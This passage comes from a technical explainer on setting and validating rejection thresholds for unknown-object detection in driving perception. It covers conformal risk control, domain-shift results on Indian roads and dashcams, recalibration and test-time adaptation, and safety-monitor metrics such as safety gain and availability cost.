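| Unknown findings labelled as healthy | 0.30% | 0.11% |

The anomaly scores of damaged tissue differ a lot from those of healthy tissue, so a threshold that suited the healthy pixels rejected much of the known damage. Separate thresholds fixed this but mislabeled many more unknown findings as known classes. The trade-off is worthwhile in a laboratory, because a pathologist will look at anything marked as damage.

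Graf and colleagues also set a limit. Among the settings that misclassified at most 0.25% of damaged pixels as healthy, they chose those with the fewest false alarms. Their validation images contained no unknown findings, so the limit could only be checked for known damage, though it happened to hold on the test images too.

On a road, it matters more which known label is wrongly assigned, and expected cost can be used to set thresholds accordingly. With the earlier weights of 80 for a missed cargo pixel labelled as road and 5 for one labelled as something the car would avoid, and an *e* of 5%, the system should reject the label "road" once *u* exceeds 0.9%, but the other labels only once *u* exceeds 13%. A single threshold for all labels would be too lax for "road", too strict for the others, or both.

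### A statistical guarantee

Suppose a team lowers the threshold until the system misses exactly 5% of the unknown pixels in its calibration images, then reports a 5% miss rate. The average miss rate on new images could easily be higher, because the team fitted the threshold to the calibration images. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) criticises engineers who call such a system "risk-controlled", since this way of tuning provides no guarantee.

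*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) describes a small correction that does provide a guarantee. Applied to missed unknowns, it works like this:

1. Collect *n* images with labelled unknown objects that played no part in training.
2. For each image and each threshold, divide the missed unknown pixels by all unknown pixels in the image. This is the missed share.
3. Average the missed share over the images. Call the result *R*.
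4. Use the highest threshold for which

*n* / (*n* + 1) · *R* + *B* / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the limit and *B* is the largest possible loss, which is 1 for a missed share. Gaillochet, Desrosiers and Lombaert (2026), in *Anatomically-Aware Conformal Prediction for Medical Image Segmentation with Random Walks*, rewrite this as a stricter target for the observed average:

*R* ≤ (*n* + 1) α / *n* − 1 / *n*

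The expected missed share on the next image is at most 5% if the average missed share on 500 calibration images is no higher than 501 × 0.05 / 500 − 1/500, or 4.81%.

The formula in effect assumes that the system will miss everything in the next image, so it adds a loss of 1 to the 500 observed losses and requires the average of all 501 to stay within 5%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) explains why this works. If the team already had the next image, it could pick the highest threshold at which the average loss over all 501 images was within 5%. Any of the 501 could equally well have been the next one, so the expected loss on the next image at that threshold would be at most 5%. The real threshold is never higher than this imaginary one, because it is chosen by assuming the worst about the missing image. Since lowering the threshold never increases the loss, the expected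 loss at the real threshold is also at most 5%.

Strict limits require many images. Even if the system misses nothing, the formula gives 1/(*n* + 1), so a 5% limit takes at least 19 images and a 1% limit at least 99. To meet the 1% limit with 99 images, the system cannot miss a single unknown pixel in any of them. With 500 images, the same limit allows an observed average of 0.80%.

Calibrating with close to the minimum number of images can ruin the output. Gaillochet and colleagues used only 20 calibration images for a network that outlines the right ventricle of the heart, so a 5% limit allowed an average error of only 0.25% on those images. The calibrated system found 99.8% of the ventricle, but it marked so much other tissue that its Dice score, a measure of overlap similar to IoU, fell from 83% to 11%. When they spread the probabilities among similar-looking pixels before calibrating,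 the score at the same limit was 50%.

The limit on missed pixels held in both cases, so meeting it is little evidence of usefulness. Testers therefore need to report coverage at the calibrated threshold alongside the guarantee. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) goes further and simultaneously bounds the error of accepted answers, the share of inputs accepted and the practical benefit.

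### When the guarantee holds

*Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson et al., 2025) states the conditions formally. Calibration and future images must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change any probabilities. New weather or a new camera breaks this condition, as the next section discusses, and so do neighbouring video frames. If each of the 12 scenes in LostAndFound-NoKnown counts once, the lowest limit that can be guaranteed with this dataset is 1/13, or 7.7%.

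The loss must also never rise as the threshold drops. The missed share meets this condition, but the error per kept pixel doesn't. If 5 of 100 kept labels are wrong and the system then rejects 20 correct ones, the error rises from 5% to 6.25%. *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction* (Mossina and Friedrich, 2025) avoids this by dividing the remaining errors by the original area instead of the kept area. The total cost from the cost matrix fails the condition too, since false alarms increase as the threshold drops.

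*Conformal Risk Control* proves that if the loss can both rise and fall as the threshold changes, the true average loss can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value. One repair is to replace each image's loss at a given threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but may make the system needlessly cautious. Another is to apply the same replacement only to the average loss over all images. This is less overcautious, but *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) explains that the guarantee then holds only in the limit of very large calibration sets. For teams that want to limit the error per accepted answer, *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) treats that quantity separately from the error averaged over all cases.

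The limit must also be achievable at some threshold. This is trivial for a detector that scores every pixel, but one that proposes objects may miss some of them at every threshold. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a railway study in which two of three pretrained detectors could not reach the required limit. It also warns that some guarantees for object detectors exclude the objects that the detector missed.

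The calibration images need labelled unknown objects, and the mix should resemble what the vehicle will meet. The average missed share of unknown pixels should include only images that contain an unknown object, because counting the others as zero lowers the average. If those others make up 90% of the set, an average of 5% allows the system to miss half of the unknown pixels in the remaining images.

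Finally, the guarantee holds only on average, over images and over repeated draws of the calibration set. An expected missed share of 5% could mean that the system misses a thin rim of every object, or one object in twenty completely. Luo and Zhou (2025), in *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation*, describe uneven miss rates as a common weakness in segmentation, with very high rates on some images and negligible ones on others. Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee the limit for every possible image. Luo and Zhou reduce the variation by grouping images by their characteristics and calibrating a threshold for each group. For a car, the groups might be near and distant objects, but the system would have to determine the group before identifying the object.

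Yeh and colleagues instead control the average over the worst cases. If the system misses everything in one image out of twenty and nothing in the rest, the average miss rate is 5% overall but 50% over the worst tenth of images. A limit on the second figure would catch this failure.

Mossina and Friedrich's method limits how often an image contains too many errors, and a tester could adapt it to missed unknowns. The guarantee might be that the system misses at most 20% of the unknown pixels in at least 90% of images. For each of 500 calibration images, the tester finds the highest threshold that keeps the missed share within 20%. The tester then sorts these thresholds from highest to lowest and uses the 451st for the system. Mossina and Friedrich tested their method on false positives in images of bowel polyps, allowing wrong pixels to make up at most 1% of the originally outlined area. Only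 16.5% of images met this limit before calibration and 92.6% did afterwards, but the system kept only 53% of the outlined area.

### Which rule to use

| | Lowest expected cost | Limit on one quantity | Conformal risk control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team must supply | A weight for each mistake and the frequency of unknown objects | A limit, and the pixels it covers | A limit, and a loss that never rises as the threshold drops |
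| Labelled unknown objects | Needed, unless the team can estimate *u* another way | Not needed for a limit on false alarms, needed for one on misses | Needed, in at least 1/α − 1 exchangeable images |
| What the team gets | The lowest average cost, if weights and frequency are right | The limit met on the data used to set it | An expected loss within the limit on similar new images |
| Main danger | A frequency taken from the test set | Mistaking the result for a guarantee | Reading an average as a promise about each scene |
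| Fits best when | People can agree on the harm of each mistake | A false alarm budget is fixed, or no unknown examples exist | An approver wants a documented bound and has many independent scenes |

A team can also combine the rules by using conformal risk control to find the highest permissible threshold, then choosing the threshold at or below it with the lowest weighted error. The guarantee still holds because lowering the threshold further can't increase the missed share. If the threshold with the lowest weighted error would have been much higher without the limit, then the limit and the weights reflect different judgments of how bad a missed object is, and the team should resolve that difference before anyone approves the system.

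## Checking the threshold in new places, weather and cameras

A threshold that works on clear days in Germany may fail at night, in India or with a cheaper camera. Conformal guarantees don't cover such a change, because the new images aren't exchangeable with the calibration images. In the new conditions, the scores of known and unknown pixels may overlap more, so that no threshold works well, or all the scores may shift together, so that a good threshold still exists but the old one is wrong.

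Suppose a team uses threshold B in the invented scene, and the car then drives through the same scene in fog. The fog figures below are also invented.

| Invented scene | Unknown pixels found at the old threshold | False alarms at the old threshold | False alarms needed to find 1,900 unknown pixels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear day | 1,900 | 19,600 | 19,600 |
| Fog, all scores fall equally | 1,200 | 1,960 | 19,600 |
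| Fog, scores overlap more | 1,600 | 19,600 | 58,800 |

If all scores fall equally, the old threshold behaves like threshold A did on the clear day. The system misses 800 cargo pixels instead of 100, yet coverage of all pixels rises from 78.5% to 96.8%, which could be mistaken for an improvement. Lowering the threshold by the same amount as the scores fell restores the clear-day results. If the scores of cargo and known pixels instead overlap more, finding 95% of the cargo means wrongly marking 60% of the known pixels as unknown, and no choice of threshold can avoid that.

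FPR95, average precision and ROC area depend only on the order of the scores. They reveal overlap, but they stay the same if every score falls equally. Running the system at its old threshold exposes both failures without telling them apart, so a tester needs both kinds of test. If *C* is the weighted error per pixel, and δ_old and δ_new are the thresholds chosen for the old and new conditions, the total change splits into two parts:

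C_new(δ_old) − C_old(δ_old) = [C_new(δ_old) − C_new(δ_new)] + [C_new(δ_new) − C_old(δ_old)]

The first bracket is the loss in performance from keeping the old threshold, and the second is the loss that remains after choosing a new one. When all scores fall by the same amount, the second bracket is zero. This split is fair only if the old and new images contain similar shares of unknown pixels.

The two failures often occur together. *Local Density-Based Anomaly Score Normalization for Domain Generalization* (Wilkinghoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes both in systems that detect faulty machines by sound. In an unfamiliar acoustic setting, normal and faulty sounds are usually harder to separate, and the best threshold also changes.

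### ISSU's results on Indian roads

ISSU was built partly to measure the effect of domain shift. Laskar and colleagues trained each detector once on Indian roads and once on Cityscapes, then tested both versions on the same Indian images. The table shows whole-image results for the static test set, as percentages. Each cell gives the result after training on Indian roads, then the result after training on Cityscapes. UNO, EAM, RbA and PEBAL use mask-based networks here and were trained with outlier objects, while PixOOD was trained only on known-class data.

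| Method | AP | FPR95 | Unknown pixels found at 5% false alarms | Closed-set mIoU | Open-mIoU at 95% detection | Open-mIoU at 5% false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| UNO | 71.4 / 55.5 | 3.0 / 92.9 | 96.9 / 79.1 | 73.7 / 68.1 | 68.4 / 12.0 | 65.9 / 65.6 |
| EAM | 76.8 / 54.5 | 4.2 / 95.4 | 96.1 / 71.7 | 73.8 / 66.8 | 68.4 / 7.9 | 67.6 / 63.4 |
| RbA | 79.1 / 56.4 | 3.9 / 80.7 | 95.9 / 78.9 | 72.9 / 57.5 | 67.8 / 11.9 | 66.5 / 55.1 |
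| PEBAL | 64.5 / 48.3 | 4.4 / 64.9 | 95.7 / 79.7 | 72.9 / 57.5 | 67.8 / 34.2 | 67.1 / 55.4 |
| PixOOD | 20.3 / 11.4 | 39.4 / 73.7 | 50.9 / 33.2 | 65.8 / 56.3 | 47.8 / 20.4 | 60.9 / 52.8 |

When trained on Indian images, UNO finds 95% of the unknown pixels while wrongly marking only 3.0% of the known ones as unknown, and its mIoU falls from 73.7% to 68.4%. When trained on Cityscapes, it still labels the known classes fairly well, with an mIoU of 68.1%. But to find 95% of the unknown pixels, it wrongly marks 92.9% of the known ones as unknown, and its open-mIoU drops to 12.0%.

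At a limit of 5% false alarms, the Cityscapes version misses 21% of unknown pixels, compared with about 3% for the version trained in India. The two versions have almost the same open-mIoU (65.6% for Cityscapes), so a team that looked only at open-mIoU would not notice that the detector had transferred poorly.

The ROC curves show why FPR95 is so extreme. Laskar and colleagues report that, after Cityscapes training, UNO and RbA find about 80% of the unknown pixels with at most 15% false alarms. The curves then flatten, and finding more unknown pixels takes a far lower threshold. The remaining objects have lower anomaly scores than most of the ordinary scene, including road and buildings, so adjusting the threshold can't separate them from it.

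Object F1 can hide the problem. For UNO on the whole image, it is 27.7% with Indian training and 27.8% with Cityscapes training, though for RbA it falls by about half, from 20.2% to 9.6%. By default, object F1 is computed at the threshold that gives the best pixel F1, which can miss the hardest objects.

### Dashcam, road-only and low-light results

ISSU's video images come from a consumer dashcam, so even a detector trained on Indian data is tested on an unfamiliar camera. The table gives FPR95, again with Indian training data first and Cityscapes second.

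| Method | Static, whole image | Dashcam, whole image | Static, road only | Dashcam, road only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| UNO | 3.0 / 92.9 | 89.7 / 92.4 | 1.2 / 90.8 | 92.3 / 90.5 |
| EAM | 4.2 / 95.4 | 91.4 / 96.4 | 1.6 / 93.4 | 96.2 / 98.3 |
| RbA | 3.9 / 80.7 | 29.4 / 91.6 | 1.7 / 68.9 | 33.7 / 87.9 |
| PEBAL | 4.4 / 64.9 | 24.7 / 79.5 | 1.9 / 40.8 | 23.8 / 67.1 |
| PixOOD | 39.4 / 73.7 | 56.5 / 80.7 | 4.3 / 5.1 | 10.1 / 10.8 |

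Switching to the dashcam raises UNO's FPR95 about as much as moving from German to Indian roads. PEBAL and RbA perform much better on the dashcam images if they were trained in India. Yet at a 5% false-alarm rate, UNO finds 84.8% of the unknown pixels in these images, compared with 77.1% for PEBAL and 76.6% for RbA. The detector that transfers best therefore depends on whether the vehicle has to find nearly everything or can accept only a few false alarms.

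The 1,140 labelled dashcam frames come from only 103 clips, around ten frames each. A few hard-to-detect objects, each appearing in multiple frames, could be enough to push FPR95 above 90%.

Switching to a higher-resolution sensor can also reduce performance. Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026), in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*, report that a standard laser-scan network had a known-class mIoU of 65% on scans from a 64-beam sensor and 37% on scans from a 128-beam one. The scans also came from different places, so the sensor may not explain the whole drop.

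PixOOD is the worst detector in the table on whole static images after Indian training, but by far the best on the road after Cityscapes training. Its road-only FPR95 on the static images barely changes, from 4.3% after Indian training to 5.1% after Cityscapes training. Laskar and colleagues attribute this to roads looking much the same in both countries. PixOOD's general-purpose pretrained features may also help. This is the most encouraging result in ISSU for a system that only has to watch the lane ahead, but it doesn't extend to the rest of the image, where PixOOD's FPR95 after Cityscapes training is 73.7%.

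Low light is hard even for detectors trained on it. ISSU's low-light group, which includes night, dawn, rain and fog, makes up 22% of the training images. On the static images, with Indian training, RbA's FPR95 is 3.4% by day and 74.4% in low light. The pooled figure is still only 3.9%, because just 132 of the 980 images are low-light. Average precision also shows little of the difference, falling only from 79.6% to 75.4%.

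PEBAL's FPR95 rises much less, from 3.7% to 16.9%, and PixOOD's rises from 32.5% to 60.6%. On the dashcam images, FPR95 rises from 23.0% by day to 74.5% in low light for RbA, and from 22.2% to 28.8% for PEBAL. The paper gives UNO and EAM identical low-light results on the static images, which looks like a copying error, so neither is used here. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) describes a similar pattern on another set of Indian roads, where detectors trained on German streets raised many false alarms, and more at night, but it shows example images rather than counts.

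### Results by object size

Laskar and colleagues also split object F1 by the size of the unknown object. These results, in percent, are for training on Indian roads.

| Method and test images | Smallest | Small | Large | Very large |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| UNO, static | 28.5 | 51.1 | 77.8 | 68.3 |
| RbA, static | 11.9 | 32.7 | 71.4 | 69.9 |
| PixOOD, static | 22.4 | 43.6 | 51.2 | 20.3 |
| UNO, dashcam | 35.2 | 49.3 | 73.2 | 41.9 |
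| RbA, dashcam | 6.5 | 20.5 | 49.3 | 39.8 |
| PixOOD, dashcam | 14.6 | 44.3 | 63.1 | 9.1 |

All three detectors do badly on the smallest objects. Distant objects look small, so this weakness leaves less distance to brake. PixOOD beats RbA on small objects but does poorly on very large ones, which it seldom outlines as a whole. A transfer test would therefore favour RbA if it had only large, nearby objects and PixOOD if it had only small, distant ones.

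In ISSU, Laskar and colleagues used the test labels to reset the threshold for every detector and test set, so that it reached 95% detection or 5% false alarms. A vehicle could not have used any of these thresholds. The results measure how far the scores overlap, but not how a threshold set in Germany would have performed in India.

### Thresholds carried over unchanged

There is less direct evidence on fixed thresholds, and most of it comes from other tasks. The closest study is probably *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, which tests an ordinary object detector, YOLOv8x, on vehicles and people rather than unknown objects. The detector is allowed to miss at most 20% of objects on average, but with a threshold calibrated on clear days in BDD100K, it misses 28% to 36% at night.

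Choosing a separate threshold for each night condition brings the miss rate back within the 20% limit, but produces 43 to 117 false alarms per image. The old threshold was therefore wrong for these conditions, but the new ones are hardly usable. Results are better for fog images from DAWN, a smaller dataset. A single threshold for all weather misses 25.1% of objects in fog, while separate thresholds keep the miss rate below 20% in every weather condition, with at most 6.2 false alarms per image. Most of the problem on DAWN therefore seems to be the choice of threshold.

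The same project found that separate weather thresholds brought practically no gain when the aim was to minimize expected cost rather than hold a fixed miss rate. With a fixed penalty for each missed object, their total cost was 0.98 to 1.03 times that of a single threshold. This makes sense if a lower threshold at night adds too many false alarms to justify the extra objects it finds. Whether a threshold needs resetting can therefore depend on the rule used to choose it.

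In medical scans, thresholds calibrated on one dataset can fail on another. In *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (2026), thresholds for 12 organs kept the share of missed tissue within the limit in at least 95% of repeated splits of the original dataset. On another dataset, the same thresholds failed to meet a 5% limit for six organs and a 10% limit for seven. Two of the five organs that passed at 10% did so only because their threshold marked everything as the organ, so they should not be counted as successes.

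### How much room the threshold has

A threshold is more likely to keep working in new conditions if nearby thresholds work almost as well. Shoeb and colleagues warn that for some detectors they don't. *Maskomaly* (2023) proposes measuring the range of workable thresholds directly, using the Maximal Detection Margin. Anomaly scores run from 0 to 1, and the tester chooses a metric and its lowest acceptable value. The margin is the length of the longest continuous range of thresholds over which the metric stays above that value. If that range runs from 0.35 to 0.60, for example, the margin is 0.25.

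Margins of detectors with different score scales aren't comparable, because squaring every score and the threshold changes the margin without changing any decision. A tester can instead compare the band with how far the scores shift between conditions. If known road pixels score 0.10 higher at night than by day, a band that extends 0.02 above the threshold offers little protection, whatever its total length.

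### Recalibrating

A team that has labelled unknown objects from the new condition can use them to set a new threshold by its original rule. This is the most dependable fix when the scores have only shifted. It requires labelling and independent scenes for every condition, as well as a way to tell which condition the vehicle is in. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, weather estimators that used only camera images failed to distinguish fog from other conditions.

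Recalibrating with only known-class images is easier. It can restore the false alarm rate, but it doesn't show how many unknown pixels the new threshold misses. *Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration for First-Shot Anomalous Sound Detection* (2026) includes a useful check. It repeatedly holds out half of the normal recordings from each setting, calibrates on the rest and measures the largest gap between the two settings' cumulative score distributions. A small gap means that one threshold would raise similar numbers of false alarms in both settings. It doesn't show that the scores still separate faults from normal sounds, since giving every recording the same score would also close the gap.

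Recalibrating without any labels is riskier. *Lev-3B* (2026) tuned a threshold on three collections of computer logs and applied it to a fourth, where its F1 was 28.4%, well below the 43.3% of a plain threshold of 0.5. Adjusting the tuned threshold to flag the same share of entries as in the old collections lowered F1 to 18.2%. This adjustment assumes that anomalies are as common in the new data as in the old. On a road, it would force the system to flag pixels as unknown on an empty motorway and to miss some unknown pixels on a street full of debris.

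Wilkinghoff and colleagues change the scores instead of the threshold. Their basic anomaly score is the distance to the nearest stored normal example, which tends to be large in a setting with few examples. They divide this distance by the sum of the distances from that stored example to its nearest neighbours, so a larger distance is needed to produce the same score in a sparse region. The method consistently improved results on several sound datasets and needs no label for the setting. It has yet to be tested on pixels in street scenes.

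### Adapting the network

Training can also aim to keep the scores stable when appearance changes. In *Generalize or Detect?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) found that networks trained to detect unknown objects also flag familiar ones with a new appearance, such as cars in unusual colours, while networks trained to ignore changes in appearance often miss unknown objects. They therefore generate training images that contain both unknown objects and changes in appearance. One part of the training loss pushes the scores of unknown pixels above those of known ones, and another keeps the scores of known pixels similar before and after the change in appearance.

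Test-time adaptation changes the network while it is in use, without labels. A simple version recalculates the averages that the network uses to normalise its features. Another, Tent, adjusts the network to make its predictions more confident, which is questionable for pixels of unknown objects because none of the network's classes is correct for them.

Gao, Yan and He (2023), in *ATTA*, designed a more selective version:

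1. Compare the image's feature averages and spreads with those from training, and estimate the probability that the image comes from an unfamiliar setting.
2. Mix the old and new averages according to that probability.
3. Fit two bell curves to the image's anomaly scores, and treat the higher one as unknown pixels.
4. Take one training step that makes the network more certain about both groups, then return to the original network before the next image.

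They added smog, colour changes and blur to Fishyscapes Static images and tested PEBAL, this time on an ordinary pixel-based network.

| PEBAL on Fishyscapes Static | FPR95, original images | FPR95, altered images |
|---|---:|---:|
| No adaptation | 1.52% | 97.17% |
| New feature averages | 2.33% | 4.26% |
| Tent | 4.09% | 4.43% |
| ATTA | 1.15% | 2.94% |

Even the simplest adaptation method recovers most of the lost performance, so the network had evidently kept the information it needed to find the objects. But the two simpler methods worsen results on the original images, and ATTA's settings were chosen on the altered images, which inflates its result there. With the same settings, ATTA lowered PEBAL's FPR95 on RoadAnomaly's real photographs only from 44.6% to 33.6%.

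A vehicle would also drive long stretches of road with no unknown objects. Step 3 fits a second bell curve even there, and the network could then train itself to label odd patches of tarmac as unknown objects. Benchmarks in which every image contains an unknown object can't test for this. According to Shoeb and colleagues, ATTA also nearly doubles the time per image. Because adaptation changes the scores, the guarantee for a threshold calibrated on the original network no longer holds.

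### Restricting and monitoring the system

A team can forbid the system to operate in conditions where it failed the test. This is easy to enforce for a country or a camera, because the operator knows both before the journey starts. Weather can change on the way, so the vehicle needs a reliable sign that it is leaving the permitted conditions, and enough time to respond.

Monitoring the share of rejected pixels can provide such a sign, because the vehicle can always count them. In the fog example, where all scores fell equally, this share drops from 21.5% to 3.2%, so the alarm must respond to falls as well as rises. The normal range must also suit the surroundings, since a market street will produce more rejections than a motorway.

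This monitor can barely detect the most important failure, which is missing unknown objects. Suppose unknown objects cover 0.02% of the pixels, and a system at threshold A normally finds 60% of them. In 100,000 pixels, the system marks about 2,000 known pixels and 12 unknown ones. If it suddenly misses every unknown object, the count drops from 2,012 to 2,000, which nobody would notice.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) offers a more formal alarm for networks that keep changing, which goes off when a lower bound on the current error exceeds an upper bound on the original error. Because there are no labels during use, the method estimates the error from the network's own uncertainty, so a crate confidently labelled as road would add little to the estimate. The best safeguard against such misses is probably to place known test objects on the road from time to time, though this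 is slow and covers few places.

### A transfer test

1. Freeze the network, the threshold and every clean-up step. Write down the limits the system must meet.
2. Collect labelled images for each new place, type of weather and camera. Change one condition at a time where possible, and use similar unknown objects at similar distances. Add ordinary footage without unknown objects.
3. Run the frozen system. For each condition, report missed objects by size and distance, missed pixels, false alarms, coverage and weighted error. *MIRTO* (2026), a test protocol for brain scans, rightly separates the false alarm budget used to choose a threshold from the false alarms that actually result.
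4. Split the new scenes in half. Choose a threshold on one half with the original rule, test it on the other half, then swap. Keep frames from the same clip together.
5. Compare the results of steps 3 and 4. The difference is the cost of keeping the old threshold.
6. Move the frozen threshold up and down until the system breaks a limit. Compare that room with the movement of known-pixel scores between conditions.
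7. If the vehicle will use recalibration or adaptation, repeat the test with it switched on, including in familiar conditions and on empty roads.

| Sign of trouble | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The old threshold breaks a limit, but the new one meets them all | The scores have moved | Recalibrate, if the vehicle can recognise the condition |
| Both thresholds break a limit | The scores overlap too much | Improve the detector or exclude the condition |
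| Coverage rises while missed objects increase | Scores have fallen | Lower the threshold and set an alarm for low rejection rates |
| FPR95 is far higher than the same rate at 90% detection | A few objects look familiar to the detector | Inspect those objects one by one |
| The pooled result is good, but one condition is bad | Too few test images come from that condition | Set limits for each condition separately |
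| A small change in the threshold breaks a limit | The workable band is narrow | Don't rely on the threshold outside the tested conditions |

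## Testing the effect on the whole vehicle

When the segmentation model marks a pixel "unknown", other software decides whether the vehicle brakes, steers around the area or carries on, so the label prevents harm only if that decision is safe.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how a system can detect an object and still respond badly. An Uber test car hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the automated driving system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The system classified objects using lidar, radar and cameras rather than labelling every pixel, but it had a class called "other" that was equivalent to "unknown". The software assumed that an "other" object would stay where it was, and treated it as an obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path.

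The lidar classed the woman as "other" 5.2 seconds before impact, when she was still outside the car's path, so the car didn't brake. Her label then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", and later to "bicycle". At each switch the system discarded her earlier positions, which it needed to detect that she was moving. A test of single images would not have revealed this fault. Testers therefore need to check what the vehicle does when an object's label switches repeatedly between "unknown" and a known class.

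Braking hard for everything unknown is not a general solution. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) warn in their survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, that emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway, and that handing control to a human is hazardous when a fast reaction is needed. Simple backup controllers are hard to design because they often need the same camera-based perception that has just failed.

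Some systems can instead use a backup sensor or look at part of the scene in higher resolution. For objects of a new class, Ferreira and colleagues advise against any response that depends on getting a better label. A lidar may still help, since it can measure the distance to a crate without classifying it.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures of what happens after an alarm. They use "monitor" for any component that checks a perception model and raises an alarm, which includes an anomaly score with a threshold. The measures rest on two quantities that the tester has to define. The safety return *S* adds up how safe the system is at every later moment, and the mission return *M* adds up its progress. Over *n* test inputs,

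safety gain = (1/*n*) Σ [*S*(model with monitor) − *S*(model alone)]

residual hazard = (1/*n*) Σ [*S*(perfect model) − *S*(model with monitor)]

availability cost = (1/*n*) Σ [*M*(model alone) − *M*(model with monitor)]

Adding the first two cancels the term for the monitored model and leaves *S*(perfect model) − *S*(model alone), the hazard of the unmonitored model. Two monitors tested on the same model and images must therefore have the same sum, so readers can use it to check published results quickly.

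On a risk–coverage curve, a needless rejection lowers coverage without creating a new danger. When the whole vehicle is tested, it can also create one, because *S* includes everything that happens after the rejection, so the safety gain may even be negative.

Suppose a team replays 1,000 simulated drives with each setting of the invented system. Some drives have cargo in the lane, and all have traffic behind the car. A drive scores −1 for safety if it ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. A perfect model would have no collisions. The results are also invented.

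| 1,000 invented drives | No rejection | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Collisions with cargo | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| Rear-end collisions after needless braking | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Safety gain | 0 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| Residual hazard | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Availability cost | 0 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

B avoids nearly all the cargo but prevents only two collisions overall, because other cars run into the back of it. Weighting collisions by severity could reverse the ranking again. If a rear-end collision does 30% as much harm as hitting the cargo, B's total harm is equivalent to 3.7 cargo collisions and A's to 5.3. A cost matrix for pixels can't determine which system is better, because the harm of a false alarm depends on the traffic behind the vehicle.

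### Simulated pedestrians and drone landings

Guerin and colleagues tested the measures in the CARLA driving simulator. In the simulation, a car drives along a city street and a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The car brakes if its object detector finds a pedestrian in a zone ahead. A monitor also stops the car if the image loses contrast or if the detections are inconsistent from one frame to the next. The team ran the scene 53 times with faults such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels.

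One score for the monitor compares its alarms with the detector's errors, frame by frame. Another score for the same monitor counts collisions with the pedestrian and the frames in which the car is moving. The table also includes a drone experiment, where availability doesn't matter because the drone is making an emergency landing.

| Experiment and scoring rule | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
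|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Driving, by detection errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Driving, by accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone, by candidate landing site | 0.805 | 0.195 | – |
| Drone, by the site finally chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | – |

The monitor looks better when scored by detection errors than by accidents. It catches about three quarters of detection errors and needlessly rejects 6.5% of frames, but it prevents only about four out of eight accidents and reduces the car's running time by 80%.

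The loss rises so steeply because a single alarm ends the run, and all later frames count as lost. If each frame had an independent 6.5% chance of a needless alarm, half the runs would stop within about the first ten of their 220 frames. A real car could usually set off again, so the figure of 0.800 is probably too pessimistic. The safety result may be too optimistic, because the simulated car stops instantly and only collisions with the pedestrian count. With about eight accidents in total, neither safety figure is precise. Still, the experiment suggests that the false alarm rate per frame is a poor guide to how often a vehicle will stop.

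The drone experiment is closer to this topic because it uses semantic segmentation. A drone that can no longer determine its position has to land in a city:

1. The network labels every pixel of a low-resolution image, with classes such as road, building, tree and low vegetation.
2. The software looks for circular areas with no road or building pixels, which become candidate landing sites.
3. The monitor segments each candidate again at full resolution and rejects it if it finds a forbidden pixel.
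4. The drone lands on the remaining candidate with the lowest hazard score. If none remains, it stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is.

Guerin and colleagues ran this on 420 images, consisting of 70 originals and five altered versions of each. The monitor's safety gain was 0.805 when measured on each candidate site but 0.108 when measured on the site finally chosen.

These two figures don't seem to be on the same scale. The first pair in the table adds up to exactly 1, so it probably gives shares of the unsafe candidates, while the hazard in the second pair adds up to 0.320. As a fairer comparison, the monitor catches about 80% of unsafe candidates but removes only 34% of the hazard from the final landing.

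That is still a large drop, and it comes from false alarms. Rejecting a good site can leave only worse ones, or none, in which case the parachute may bring the drone down on a road. Scoring by candidate does not measure this, because it counts only the unsafe sites that the monitor misses. A car can face the same problem if false alarms cover the hard shoulder, which may be the only safe place to pull over.

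### Runway images and random rejection

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) found the same tension in aircraft landing. It tested a network that draws a box around the runway in an image, which is object detection rather than segmentation. The network made an error in 20.2% of 2,212 computer-generated images.

The study compared three monitors. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the range the system was designed for. The second checks whether the image has unusual brightness, saturation or similar properties. The third compares the network's internal features with those from correct detections.

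With all three monitors switched on, safety gain was 0.097, residual hazard 0.105 and availability cost 0.311. The monitors therefore rejected about half of the images with errors and 39% of the images the network handled correctly. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

The result looks even weaker when compared with random rejection. Together the monitors rejected 40.8% of all images. Rejecting the same share at random would, on average, remove 40.8% of the errors, for a safety gain of 0.082. The last column below applies this calculation to each monitor.

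| Monitor | Safety gain | Availability cost | Images rejected | Gain from random rejection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Position and angle | 0.046 | 0.159 | 20.5% | 0.041 |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.150 | 19.1% | 0.039 |
| Network features | 0.040 | 0.066 | 10.6% | 0.021 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.311 | 40.8% | 0.082 |

Only the monitor of network features is clearly better than random rejection, with about twice the gain. This comparison is a little unfair to the position monitor, which is meant to enforce the design limits whether or not the network makes a mistake.

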